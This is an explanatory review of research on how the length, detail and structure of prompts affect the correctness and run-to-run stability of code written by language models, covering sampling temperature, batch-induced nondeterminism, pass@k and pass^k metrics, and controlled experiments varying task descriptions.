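# How Prompt Length, Detail and Structure Affect the Reliability of Code Written by Language Models

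## How a model turns a prompt into code, and how correctness and stability are measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can turn a description of a function in ordinary English into code in Python or almost any other programming language, which has made it a common tool for writing software. The input text is called the prompt. It may be one line or many pages, and two prompts for the same job can lead to quite different code.

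People who ask a model for code want it to be correct, meaning that it does what they had in mind, and stable, meaning that the same prompt returns much the same program each time. The word "reliable" covers both, and people giving advice about prompts often switch between the two meanings. Code can have one property without the other, since a model can return the same wrong program every time or a different working program each time.

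Most of that advice concerns the prompt's length, its layout, how much detail it gives about the task, and what it requires of the answer. Judging the evidence takes some knowledge of how a model turns a prompt into code and how researchers measure whether that code is correct or stable.

### The parts of a prompt

A small coding prompt might contain the following.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| System prompt | You write Python for a data team. Use only the standard library. |
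| Task description | Return the second largest number in a list. |
| Signature | `def second_largest(values: list[int]) -> int:` |
| Constraint | Do not modify the input list. |
| Example | `second_largest([4, 9, 7])` returns `7` |
| Response requirement | Reply with the code only. |

The system prompt holds instructions that come before the user's request and apply to every task. The task description specifies what the code must do. A signature fixes the function's name, its inputs and the type of its result. It is a response requirement, since any test will call the function by that exact name, but it also includes a little of the task description (here, that the function takes whole numbers and returns one whole number).

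Some prompts specify the format of the response so that software can process it. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ended every prompt with a request for Python code in Markdown, because ChatGPT's replies mixed code with prose and the study's script had to find the code. Other prompts have few visibly separate parts. Each prompt in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), consists of the opening lines of a Python file, with a function signature followed by a docstring, a quoted note that contains the description and often a few examples.

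Small edits to the `second_largest` prompt show how length, detail, number of instructions and structure differ. Adding "Please take great care, this matters a lot to us" makes the prompt longer without specifying anything more about the function. Changing the example to "`second_largest([9, 9, 7])` returns `7`" adds detail without adding length, because it shows that two equal numbers count once, which the prompt had left unclear. Adding "Use type hints, write a docstring, keep lines under 80 characters" gives the model three more instructions, none of which affects what the function should return. Putting a heading over each part changes only the structure, apart from the few words the headings add.

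Length, detail and structure tend to change together in real prompts, so experimenters have to separate them deliberately. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency to make 27 versions of each prompt. The versions with more constraints were also longer. Jadhav and colleagues regard this as inherent to the subject, since real prompts are long because they contain many constraints. That is a fair description of practice, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of extra words from the effect of extra demands. Interpreting any finding that long prompts do worse likewise requires knowing what made them long.

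### Choosing one token at a time

A model produces a program piece by piece. The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks, stretches of white space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

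$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A routine called the decoder then picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model scores the vocabulary again using the extended text, and the two steps repeat until the program ends.

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the highest-scoring token. The tutorial *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with four candidate tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first four columns of figures below come from the tutorial. The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent runs pick the same token.

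| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% |

The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

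Each token a model chooses becomes part of the text it continues, so one choice can affect the tokens that follow. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that one run writes with `WHERE status = 'active'` and another with `WHERE status IN ('active', 'pending')`. The runs diverge at a single token, and the queries fetch different customers. If two runs have a probability ε of diverging at each token, the probability that they diverge somewhere in *n* tokens is 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε at 0.1%, that is about 26% for a 300-token program and 63% for a 1,000-token program. Many of these divergences are harmless, such as naming a variable `total` in one run and `result` in the other. The formula also assumes that every token is equally likely to cause a divergence, which is far from true.

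Developers have long lowered the temperature to get steadier code, but that option is disappearing. Jadhav and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model (one that generates long hidden reasoning before its answer), accepts only temperature 1. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, shows an error message with the same restriction for a GPT-5 model. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting without an error, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. With these models, the wording of the prompt is one of the few ways developers can still control the output.

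### Why temperature 0 still gives different outputs

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but a hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers for many customers, often still returns different code when given the same prompt again. Ouyang and colleagues got varying programs from ChatGPT even at temperature 0. The best explanation so far is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by Horace He that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025.

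It starts with computers rounding numbers to a limited number of significant digits, which means the order of an addition can change its result. In Python, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In the post, eight numbers that should sum to zero gave 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

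A model's scores are the result of a vast number of such sums. Processors speed up a sum by splitting it into pieces, and the software chooses the split according to the size of the tables of numbers being multiplied. That size depends partly on how many requests the server is handling together as a batch, which varies with traffic. The additions for the same prompt can therefore happen in a different order at busy times than at quiet ones, which makes the scores differ in their last digits. Usually this has no effect, but when the two leading tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues a different text.

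Two tests suggest that parallel hardware alone doesn't explain why the same prompt can produce different outputs. The popular explanation is that thousands of processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, and the additions happen in whatever order they finish. But when Horace He multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor, every result matched to the last bit. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a similar control on whole models. When they ran the same text through a model twice on its own, the highest-scoring token never changed. When they ran it in a batch of 32, one small model's highest-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, and at all 62 the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart.

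The most convincing evidence for the batch effect comes from an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab. The company sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request, for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman, a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand answers were identical. Nothing else had changed, so the batch effect accounts for all the variation in that test. The new routines were slower, and a trial job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with their best version.

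*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often batching changes the next token in generated code, counting only up to the point where the two texts first differ. Across five open models, the rate on HumanEval was 0.51% to 1.27% per token, five to thirteen times the 0.1% in the illustration above. If those rates applied uniformly to every token, a 300-token program would have a 78% to 98% chance of diverging. The real figure for a given prompt could be much lower or higher, because the flips cluster at near-ties and some programs contain very few of these. Correcting an average of only 0.93 to 2.35 tokens per answer was enough to make batched answers match a fixed reference.

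Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that length can affect the noise, whatever the text means. In one small model on one type of processor, batching disturbed the scores at more than half of all positions when the text was 384 tokens long and the batch held 8 or 16 requests, but at none when the text was 512 tokens long. They warn against treating this as a remedy, since the pattern is an incidental effect of one software library. Still, a developer who gets identical output every time from a prompt at one length has learned little about whether the same will happen with a paragraph added.

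Engineers have since worked on more efficient ways to make output repeatable. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a deterministic mode built into SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast arithmetic and checks every token against a recomputation in a fixed order. Chu and colleagues check only tokens where the top two scores are close. This meant checking 15% and 19% of tokens on two of their models, but about half on a reasoning model. A more precise number format also works. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching changed 320 tokens in bfloat16, the compact format that servers commonly use, and none in the 32-bit format, which needs about twice the memory and computation.

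Only whoever runs the server can apply these remedies. The author of a prompt cannot choose the batch or the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also alter outputs, most of all in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the rest of the reasoning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same noise may also matter above temperature 0, because it shifts the probabilities themselves. At temperature 1, though, ordinary sampling is almost certainly the bigger source of variation.

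### Measuring correctness

Researchers usually call a program correct if it passes hidden tests, which check the intended behaviour and are not shown to the model. A hidden test for `second_largest` might call it with `[9, 9, 7]` and check that it returns 7. Chen and colleagues argued for such tests over the older practice of comparing a program's text with a reference solution. The same job can be done by many differently written programs, and when they scored correct and incorrect programs by textual similarity, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

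HumanEval came with an average of 7.7 tests per problem, too few to catch many wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes a much larger set of tests for the same problems, which lowered almost every model's score, by up to 19.3% for single attempts. Scores can also be too low for reasons unrelated to the code. When Jadhav and colleagues required answers in JSON, a format for passing data between programs, some line breaks were doubly encoded, and nearly every program failed until the extraction script repaired the line breaks.

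The simplest score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Two others use repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of *k* attempts solves, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer-service agents, is the share that every one of *k* attempts solves. If a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them pass, the standard estimates for that task are

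$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. The formulas give the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* include at least one success, or consist entirely of successes. With six passes in ten attempts and *k* = 3, pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 17%.

The two measures can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model, and the right one to use depends on how the code will be used. Pass@k suits a developer who can test several candidates and keep the one that works. It rewards variety because only one attempt has to succeed. Chen and colleagues, for example, got the best pass@1 from one of their models at temperature 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. Pass^k suits an automated pipeline in which nobody inspects each result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals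 for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds 75% of the time but succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

Averages over tasks can hide differences in stability. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same pass@1, 50%, as a model that solves each task half the time. Over five attempts, however, the first has a pass^5 of 50% and the second about 3%. Small samples can also mislead. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that success on every observed attempt does not establish a success rate of 100%. A prompt that works 87% of the time will pass five out of five attempts about half the time. Coding agents run commands and edit files over many steps, so their attempts have more places to diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published work on these agents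 too often reports pass@1 from a single run.

### Measuring how alike two programs are

None of these scores measures stability alone. Ten failed attempts score zero whether they all fail in the same way or in ten different ways. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare the programs with one another. Ouyang and colleagues requested each program five times and compared the outputs, text and syntax trees. Three possible bodies for `second_largest` show how much the choice of comparison matters.

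```python
# A
return sorted(set(values))[-2]

# B
top = max(values)
return max(v for v in values if v != top)

# C
return sorted(values)[-2]
```

A and B return the same answer for every list with at least two different numbers. C counts a repeated maximum twice, so for `[9, 9, 7]` it returns 9, while A and B return 7.

To compare programs by their outputs, Ouyang and colleagues use the output equivalence rate, the share of tests on which all the programs return the same output, whether or not it is correct. On the tests `[4, 9, 7]` and `[9, 9, 7]`, the pair A and B scores 100% and the pair A and C scores 50%.

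To compare text, they used two measures that split programs into pieces at white space. The edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one program into the other. With the signature included, A is one edit from C and twelve from B, so C is closer to A by this measure even though C is the one that behaves differently. The other measure takes the longest sequence of pieces that both programs contain in the same order and divides its length by the length of the first program. With A as the first program, B and C both score 0.86, because each contains six of A's seven pieces in the same order.

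A syntax tree represents a program as nested constructs such as loops, calls and comparisons, ignoring spacing. Ouyang and colleagues used a tool that normalises the trees and measures the difference between them. C is again close to A, since it lacks only the call to `set`, while B has an entirely different structure.

Outputs matter most to users of the software. Text and syntax trees matter more to a programmer reviewing the code, who would have to read B from scratch even after approving A. The output measure is also only as good as its tests. If `[4, 9, 7]` were the only test, all three programs would produce the same output.

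### One prompt with two readings

The `second_largest` prompt is underspecified, meaning it fits several programs that behave differently. Its one example, `[4, 9, 7]`, fits both A and C. Suppose the author wants equal numbers to count once and the hidden tests include a list with a repeated maximum. Suppose also that the model follows the intended reading in 60% of runs and then codes it correctly 90% of the time, while code for the other reading always fails. A run then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, and five independent runs all succeed with probability 0.54<sup>5</sup>, or about 5%.

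If adding the sentence "Count equal numbers once" to the prompt raises the chance that the model follows the intended reading from 60% to 95%, a single run succeeds 85.5% of the time, and five runs in a row all succeed about 46% of the time. The table also includes the two extreme cases, in which the model always follows the same reading.

| Runs with the intended reading | One run succeeds | All five succeed | At least one of five succeeds | Two runs share a reading |
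|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 5% | 98% | 52% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 46% | over 99.9% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 59% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Adding the four words makes five straight successes about ten times as likely. A team that tracked only pass@5 would hardly notice, since that score was already 98% before the change. Even if every run follows the intended reading, all five succeed only 59% of the time. The remaining failures are coding mistakes, which explaining duplicates further won't fix.

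Serious benchmarks also have mismatches between prompts and tests. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The audit found that an agent could fail because the task asked for a script without specifying its location, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. Anthropic says such ambiguity adds noise to the metrics.

Variation between runs shows up when somebody runs the prompt again. In the last row of the table, however, every run follows the wrong reading, so all the programs fail, and they agree with one another except where a coding slip changes the output. Repeating the prompt gives no warning, and the agreement may even look reassuring. The error will come to light only if a test includes a repeated maximum or a reader thinks of that case.

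## Repeated runs of the same prompt, and the link with prompt length

The simplest way to see how much a prompt's results vary is to run it several times and compare the programs. Ouyang and colleagues were the first to do this systematically for ChatGPT's code, and later papers still quote their figures. They found that code for problems with longer descriptions had more bugs and varied more from run to run. Anyone deciding how much to put in a prompt needs to know whether the length caused these differences.

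The figures below come from the 2024 revision of the study, which tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that newer models have since replaced.

### Five programs for each of 829 problems

The problems came from three benchmarks. CodeContests has 165 programming competition problems, each requiring a program that gives the right output within a time limit. APPS mixes introductory exercises, interview questions and competition problems, and Ouyang and colleagues drew 500 of them at random. HumanEval has 164 short functions to write. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 at its default temperature of 1, with five separate requests per problem.

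| | CodeContests | APPS | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average description length, in characters | 1,989 | 1,664 | 451 |
| Average share of tests passed | 16% | 42% | 63% |
| Average share of tests on which all five programs match | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Average share of tests on which two programs match | 27% | 47% | 67% |
| Problems where no test output matches across all five | 75.76% | 51.00% | 47.56% |
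| Problems where one program passes every test and another passes none | 3.64% | 10.40% | 39.63% |

Ouyang and colleagues overstate the result in the fifth row when they conclude that ChatGPT mostly wrote programs with completely different behaviour. If four programs return the same output on every test and the fifth always crashes because it lacks an import, the five-way agreement is 0%, even though six of the ten pairs agree completely. Pairwise agreement is much higher, at 67% for HumanEval. However, the measure counts identical error messages as a match, which raises the scores. Leaving errors out lowers the five-way average on CodeContests from 9% to 6%.

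*Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) also misreports these figures. It reports that ChatGPT gave "bit-for-bit identical" solutions on 24.24% of CodeContests items, 49.00% of APPS and 52.44% of HumanEval. Those numbers are the shares in the fifth row subtracted from 100%, so they count problems where the five programs matched on at least one test, even if their code differed.

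The last row matters more to a developer. On 65 of the 164 HumanEval problems, one program passed every test and another passed none. This happened on only six CodeContests problems, mainly because nearly all the programs there were bad. CodeContests, which has the longest descriptions, had the least stable output but the most stable pass rate.

Lowering the temperature to 0 made the programs more alike but no more correct. On CodeContests, the share of problems with no common output fell from 75.76% to 43.64%, while the share of tests passed went from 16% to 15%. At temperature 0, the share of problems with no common output was 27.40% on APPS and 18.29% on HumanEval. The remaining variation comes from the servers, and another experiment by Ouyang and colleagues fits that explanation. When they asked for five answers in a single request, the CodeContests programs were textually identical,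 whereas programs from five separate requests differed by an average of 23 edits.

At temperature 1, GPT-4's five programs matched on 35% of CodeContests tests, against 9% for GPT-3.5. That is nearly four times the agreement, though Ouyang and colleagues describe GPT-4 as slightly more deterministic. Lowering the temperature to 0 raised GPT-4's figure only to 37%. Its programs still passed only 14% of the tests, which was no better than GPT-3.5's.

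### Longer descriptions or harder problems?

Ouyang and colleagues calculated correlations between features of each problem and their measures of similarity. On CodeContests, problems with longer descriptions had lower pass rates and less similar text and syntax trees, at both temperature 0 and 1. They suspect that a longer description makes it harder for ChatGPT to understand what the code must do, but they say they do not aim to draw causal conclusions from these correlations.

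That caution is necessary because each problem had only one description, so length was not varied separately from the problem's difficulty or the amount of code it needed. Higher official difficulty levels and higher ratings on Codeforces, a competition site, also correlated with less similar text. Each correlation covered only one of these features, so it is unclear how much of the length effect would remain among equally difficult problems.

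Two examples are meant to illustrate the effect. The long one, "Two Arrays", has a description of 2,149 characters. Its five programs did not match on any test, their pass rates varied widely, and they differed by an average of 111.5 edits. The short one, "Managing Telephone Poles", produced five programs that passed every test and differed by an average of 3.5 edits. But its description has 1,511 characters, 70% of the length of the long one and more than three times the HumanEval average. The 638 extra characters seem unlikely to explain such a large difference in results.

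The difficulty of the tasks is a better explanation. "Managing Telephone Poles" requires the sum of the squared distances from each point of a grid to the nearest pole. "Two Arrays" requires a program that keeps two lists of numbers up to date under three kinds of change, each applied to a whole stretch of a list, and that also computes sums of Fibonacci numbers whose positions depend on both lists. A plain loop would give the right answers but be too slow on long lists, so the program needs an elaborate data structure. A competitor would find "Two Arrays" much harder, however short its description.

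Harder problems also tend to need longer programs. The number of edits between two programs grows with their length, even if they differ in the same proportion, and a longer program has more tokens at which two runs can diverge. Both effects would make long problems look less stable even if the model fully understood the description.

The best evidence for the difficulty explanation comes from outside programming. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models failed longer mathematics problems more often, with a rank correlation of 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between failure and the length of the reference solution was 0.32. The models never saw those solutions, so this second correlation must reflect something about the problems or the habits of the people who wrote them up. Since solution length predicts failure at least as well as prompt length does, prompt length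 may well be another sign of difficulty.

Contest programming shows a similar pattern. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), models explained their solutions to 83 problems in prose before writing the code. For several models, longer explanations and longer programs were associated with failure, which the paper attributes mainly to harder problems needing more of both. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, once on each of 865 tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, tasks with longer and more complex reference solutions failed more often. Single measures of complexity accounted for up to 32% of the variation in failure rates. They found no significant relationship on HumanEval or on two other sets of mostly shorter functions. The reference solutions average about 30 lines on LiveCodeBench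 and six on HumanEval, so the shorter functions may be too simple for differences in difficulty to show.

All six models failed 76 of the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, one of those other sets. Many of the failures occurred because the prompt omitted something the tests checked, such as the column names of an output file. Despite the warning about length, a longer prompt that included those names would have given the models a better chance.

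For ordinary software, length seems to matter less. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (Donato, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 548 Java methods that developers had published after its training data ended. GPT-4o wrote each method ten times at each of four temperatures, given the signature, the explanatory comment and the rest of the class. Longer methods were less likely to compile and pass the tests, but the correlation was only about −0.2 at every temperature, which accounts for around 4% of the variation. Some short methods were hard because they relied on libraries newer than the training data, and some long ones were easy because they resembled well-known algorithms.

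A correlation with length can also miss the effect of the model's familiarity with a problem. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, gave GPT-3.5 728 problems from the practice site LeetCode. The rate at which the site accepted its code showed a 48.14% advantage for problems from before its training data ended over newer ones. The prompts had the same form for old and new problems.

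Task difficulty probably explains most of the correlation with prompt length that Ouyang and colleagues found. Their data can't rule out some direct harm from long descriptions, and testing for it requires giving the model the same task described at different lengths.

### Asking for concise code, or for reasoning first

In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues added an instruction to the standard request for Python code and again collected five programs for each problem. The instruction was either to "make the code as concise as possible" or to reason step by step before writing the code, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting.

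At temperature 1, the instructions made almost no difference on CodeContests. The five programs matched on 10% of tests with the concise prompt, 9% with the standard one and 10% with the step-by-step one. At temperature 0, the match rates differed more between the three prompts.

| CodeContests, temperature 0 | Concise | Standard | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
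| Average share of tests on which all five programs match | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Problems where no test output matches across all five | 69 of 165 | 72 of 165 | 76 of 165 |
| Longest common sequence, as a share of the first program | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Average edits between programs | 11.8 | 23.5 | 39.3 |

(The running text of the paper gives 0.07 for the common sequence under the concise prompt, a misprint for the 0.70 in its table.)

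Asking for concise code made the text of the programs much more alike, though part of the drop in edits is automatic, since a program half as long has about half as many places to edit. It hardly changed how the programs behaved. Average agreement on outputs rose by 0.02, and only three fewer problems had no matching output. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect. It lowered agreement on outputs by about a quarter, making this the least stable prompt, yet its programs passed the most tests. Their syntax trees, however, were more alike than those of the standard programs, with an average similarity between pairs of 0.72 against 0.67.

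The number of tokens explains much of this pattern. *Beyond Reproducibility* notes that numerical noise affects shorter answers less because they contain fewer tokens that it could change. At the lowest rate of divergence that Chu and colleagues measured, about 0.5% per token, two runs would diverge 78% of the time for a 300-token program and 53% of the time for a program half as long. If the chance per token at temperature 1 were 5%, runs of either program would diverge more than 99.9% of the time, and shortening the code would make almost no difference. Reasoning adds many tokens before the code begins, and a small difference there can lead the model to another algorithm.

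Ouyang and colleagues end by recommending prompts with "detailed instructions, a clear structure, and concrete response requirements" to reduce randomness. They did not test any of these, apart from the narrow request for concise code, and they list the influence of the prompt among the questions they had not fully considered. Their one relevant observation, the correlation with length, would be evidence against detailed instructions if it were causal. The advice may still be right, but it needs evidence from other studies.

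### Repeated runs with newer models

Later models give more consistent results on the same short functions. In July 2025, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, ran every HumanEval problem ten times through GPT-4o at its default settings. With the original prompts, the code passed every time on 123 of the 164 problems, never passed on six, and passed only some of the time on the other 35 (21%). Ouyang and colleagues had earlier run GPT-3.5 five times per problem, and on 40% of the problems it wrote at least one program that passed every test and at least one that passed none.

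Thureck and colleagues also rewrote the prompts in other formats, which increased their total length by up to 21%. The longest version, in JSON, had an average pass rate of 0.901, against 0.886 for the original. The difference is not statistically significant, and much of the added text was headings and punctuation, so this is a weak test of the effect of length. Still, the results show no sign of the harm that the old correlation might suggest.

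Code for harder functions still varies a great deal between runs, even with very thorough prompts. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 tasks from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend or vibrate. Each prompt had a signature and a long docstring that covered the formulas, the dimensions of the arrays and the conditions for raising an error. Based on five single attempts per task, Claude Opus 5 had a 90.6% chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) and a 65.9% chance of three successes (pass^3). Three runs of the same detailed prompt would therefore give a mixture of right and wrong code about a quarter of the time.

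In the same benchmark, a longer prompt can go with an easier task. Some tasks exist in several versions that ask for the same function but supply different amounts of finished helper code. One plate-bending task comes with five helper functions, one or none. The version with all five has the longest prompt and leaves the least code to write. Across these versions, a correlation between length and failure could easily run in the opposite direction from the one on CodeContests.

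The choice of model can matter more than anything in the prompt. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked each model for the same kind of priority queue up to 50 times at temperature 0. In Python, Claude Sonnet 4 returned identical code in all 50 runs, and Mistral Medium returned 50 different programs. All of them passed their tests, though the models wrote those tests themselves. A second experiment, in Rust with tests in the prompt, shows that variation between runs can be harmless or can affect whether the code works. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six versions in ten runs, and all six passed. Mistral Medium again wrote 50 different programs, but only 31 of them compiled and passed.

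Models of similar standing also differ in how much their results vary between runs on more varied tasks. In *COMPASS* (2025), the average standard deviation of the correctness score across repeated runs was 17.4 for Claude Opus 4 and 10.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall scores can stay stable while individual results change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times from the same prompt. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed for ten requirements.

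None of these newer studies tests whether prompt length correlates with the similarity of repeated programs, so that part of the original finding remains untested on current models. The link between length and failure does reappear, but the length measured is that of the solution or the method to be written, and the natural explanation is that longer code is harder to get right.

A later study found an effect partly similar to that of asking for concise code. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 system prompts describing fictional people, and ran 12 programming tasks five times with each prompt. One prompt described a minimalist engineer at small startups whose code is usually shorter than his teammates'. With this prompt, Opus's answers were 30% shorter than with no character, and the syntax trees of its repeated programs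 were much more alike, by 1.11 standard deviations. The share of tests passed went from 0.92 to 0.90, so the more consistent code was no more correct, although the initial score left little room for improvement.

This result matters because the earlier benefit appeared only at temperature 0, which many current models no longer offer. Salomon and colleagues ran everything at the default temperature because neither model they tested accepted the one they had planned to use. The gain in similarity is hard to attribute to token counts alone. A second character, a thorough engineer, made Opus's answers 16% longer but left their structural similarity unchanged. The minimalist's biography also described him as sceptical of abstraction, which may have narrowed the range of designs the model considered. Salomon and colleagues did not test the remark about short code on its own. They have no usable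 similarity result for GPT-5.5, because several of its answers hit the length limit and came back empty.

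## Controlled experiments that add or remove task detail

The correlations Ouyang and colleagues found don't show whether long descriptions themselves do harm. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) tested the effect of detail directly, with 41 prompts for each of 284 programming tasks.

### From a bare signature to a full walkthrough

The tasks were the 164 HumanEval problems and 120 from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific computing in C++. Half of the ParEval tasks require ordinary serial code, and the other half require OpenMP, a standard way of spreading work over several processor cores. Zi and colleagues changed only the description in each task, keeping the signature and any imports or helper functions.

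To get the fullest description, Zi and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the benchmark's reference solution and asked it to describe the function step by step, with every detail. They then tested the descriptions on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and required a pass@1 of at least 0.8. On ParEval, 25 descriptions fell short, so they edited or regenerated them. All the other prompts come from these descriptions.

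| Kind of prompt | How they made it | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Bare signature | No description | 1 |
| Summary | A second model condensed the full text to at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words | 7 |
| Sampled paragraphs | They kept 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs at random, four times each | 16 |
| Masked sentences | They cut one block of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, at four positions | 16 |
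| Full description | The whole text | 1 |

Eight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, answered each prompt once with greedy decoding. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 0.280 (46 tasks) from the function signature alone, probably because names like `intersperse` reveal what the function should do and because some HumanEval problems have leaked into training data. The score rose to 0.799 with a 50-word summary and 0.860 with 100 words. Beyond 100 words, the gains were small and uneven.

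| Description given to Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.483 |
| 200-word summary | 0.921 | 0.800 |
| Full | 0.860 | 0.967 |
| The benchmark's own | 0.866 | 0.667 |

Zi and colleagues suggest that the drop from 0.921 to 0.860 on HumanEval may come from redundant text overloading the model. The drop is only ten tasks out of 164, measured with one answer per prompt and one summary per length, so it is weak evidence that long descriptions do harm. The last row is more informative, because HumanEval's own short descriptions did as well as the full walkthrough. The extra detail did not help on tasks that the original text already described adequately.

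On the parallel-programming tasks, by contrast, the score kept rising with prompt length. Replacing the benchmark's original prompts with the full descriptions raised the number of OpenMP tasks solved from 40 to 58 out of 60, and the score on serial ParEval tasks from 0.800 to 0.983. Smaller models also needed more help. With 80% of the paragraphs, the 14-billion-parameter model outscored the 1.5-billion-parameter one by 0.16 on HumanEval and by 0.34 on OpenMP.

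Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored lower on HumanEval with 80% of the paragraphs of the full text (0.747) than with a 50-word summary. This comparison separates length from detail better than the main curve does, because the summary is far shorter but covers the whole task, while the sampled text omits part of it. Sampling also shuffled the paragraphs, so part of the loss may come from the steps being out of order.

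### What the fullest prompts gave away

To find out which kinds of detail helped, Zi and colleagues had one model list the types of detail and another label every summary. Nearly all the summaries stated the task's goal, whatever their length. Longer summaries were much more likely to describe the core behaviour, the input format, the output format, the handling of edge cases, and the steps of the implementation. Because scores rose over the same range of lengths, Zi and colleagues suggest writing these details down first.

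This is only an inference from frequency. Longer summaries contain more of almost everything, and nobody tested the effect of adding or removing only the edge cases. Zi and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

The breakdown into steps also differs in kind from the other four. One ParEval task asks for the inverse Fourier transform, which rebuilds a signal from its frequencies, and supplies a function for the forward transform. The full description lists the steps: flip the sign of the imaginary part of every number, run the forward transform, flip the signs again and divide by the number of elements. Even the ten-word summary gives the method: "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform." A caller of the function doesn't need to know the method, but it makes the task easy, and anyone who can write that summary has already worked out most of the solution.

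So the rise from 0.667 to 0.967 reflects both clearer requirements and an algorithm supplied in the prompt, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The screening also biases the result, because Zi and colleagues reworked 19 of the 60 OpenMP prompts after the same model had done badly on them. If all 19 first drafts had failed, the score could have been at most 41 out of 60, or 0.683, barely above the 0.667 from the benchmark's own prompts. The first drafts' true score must lie somewhere between 0.683 and 0.967.

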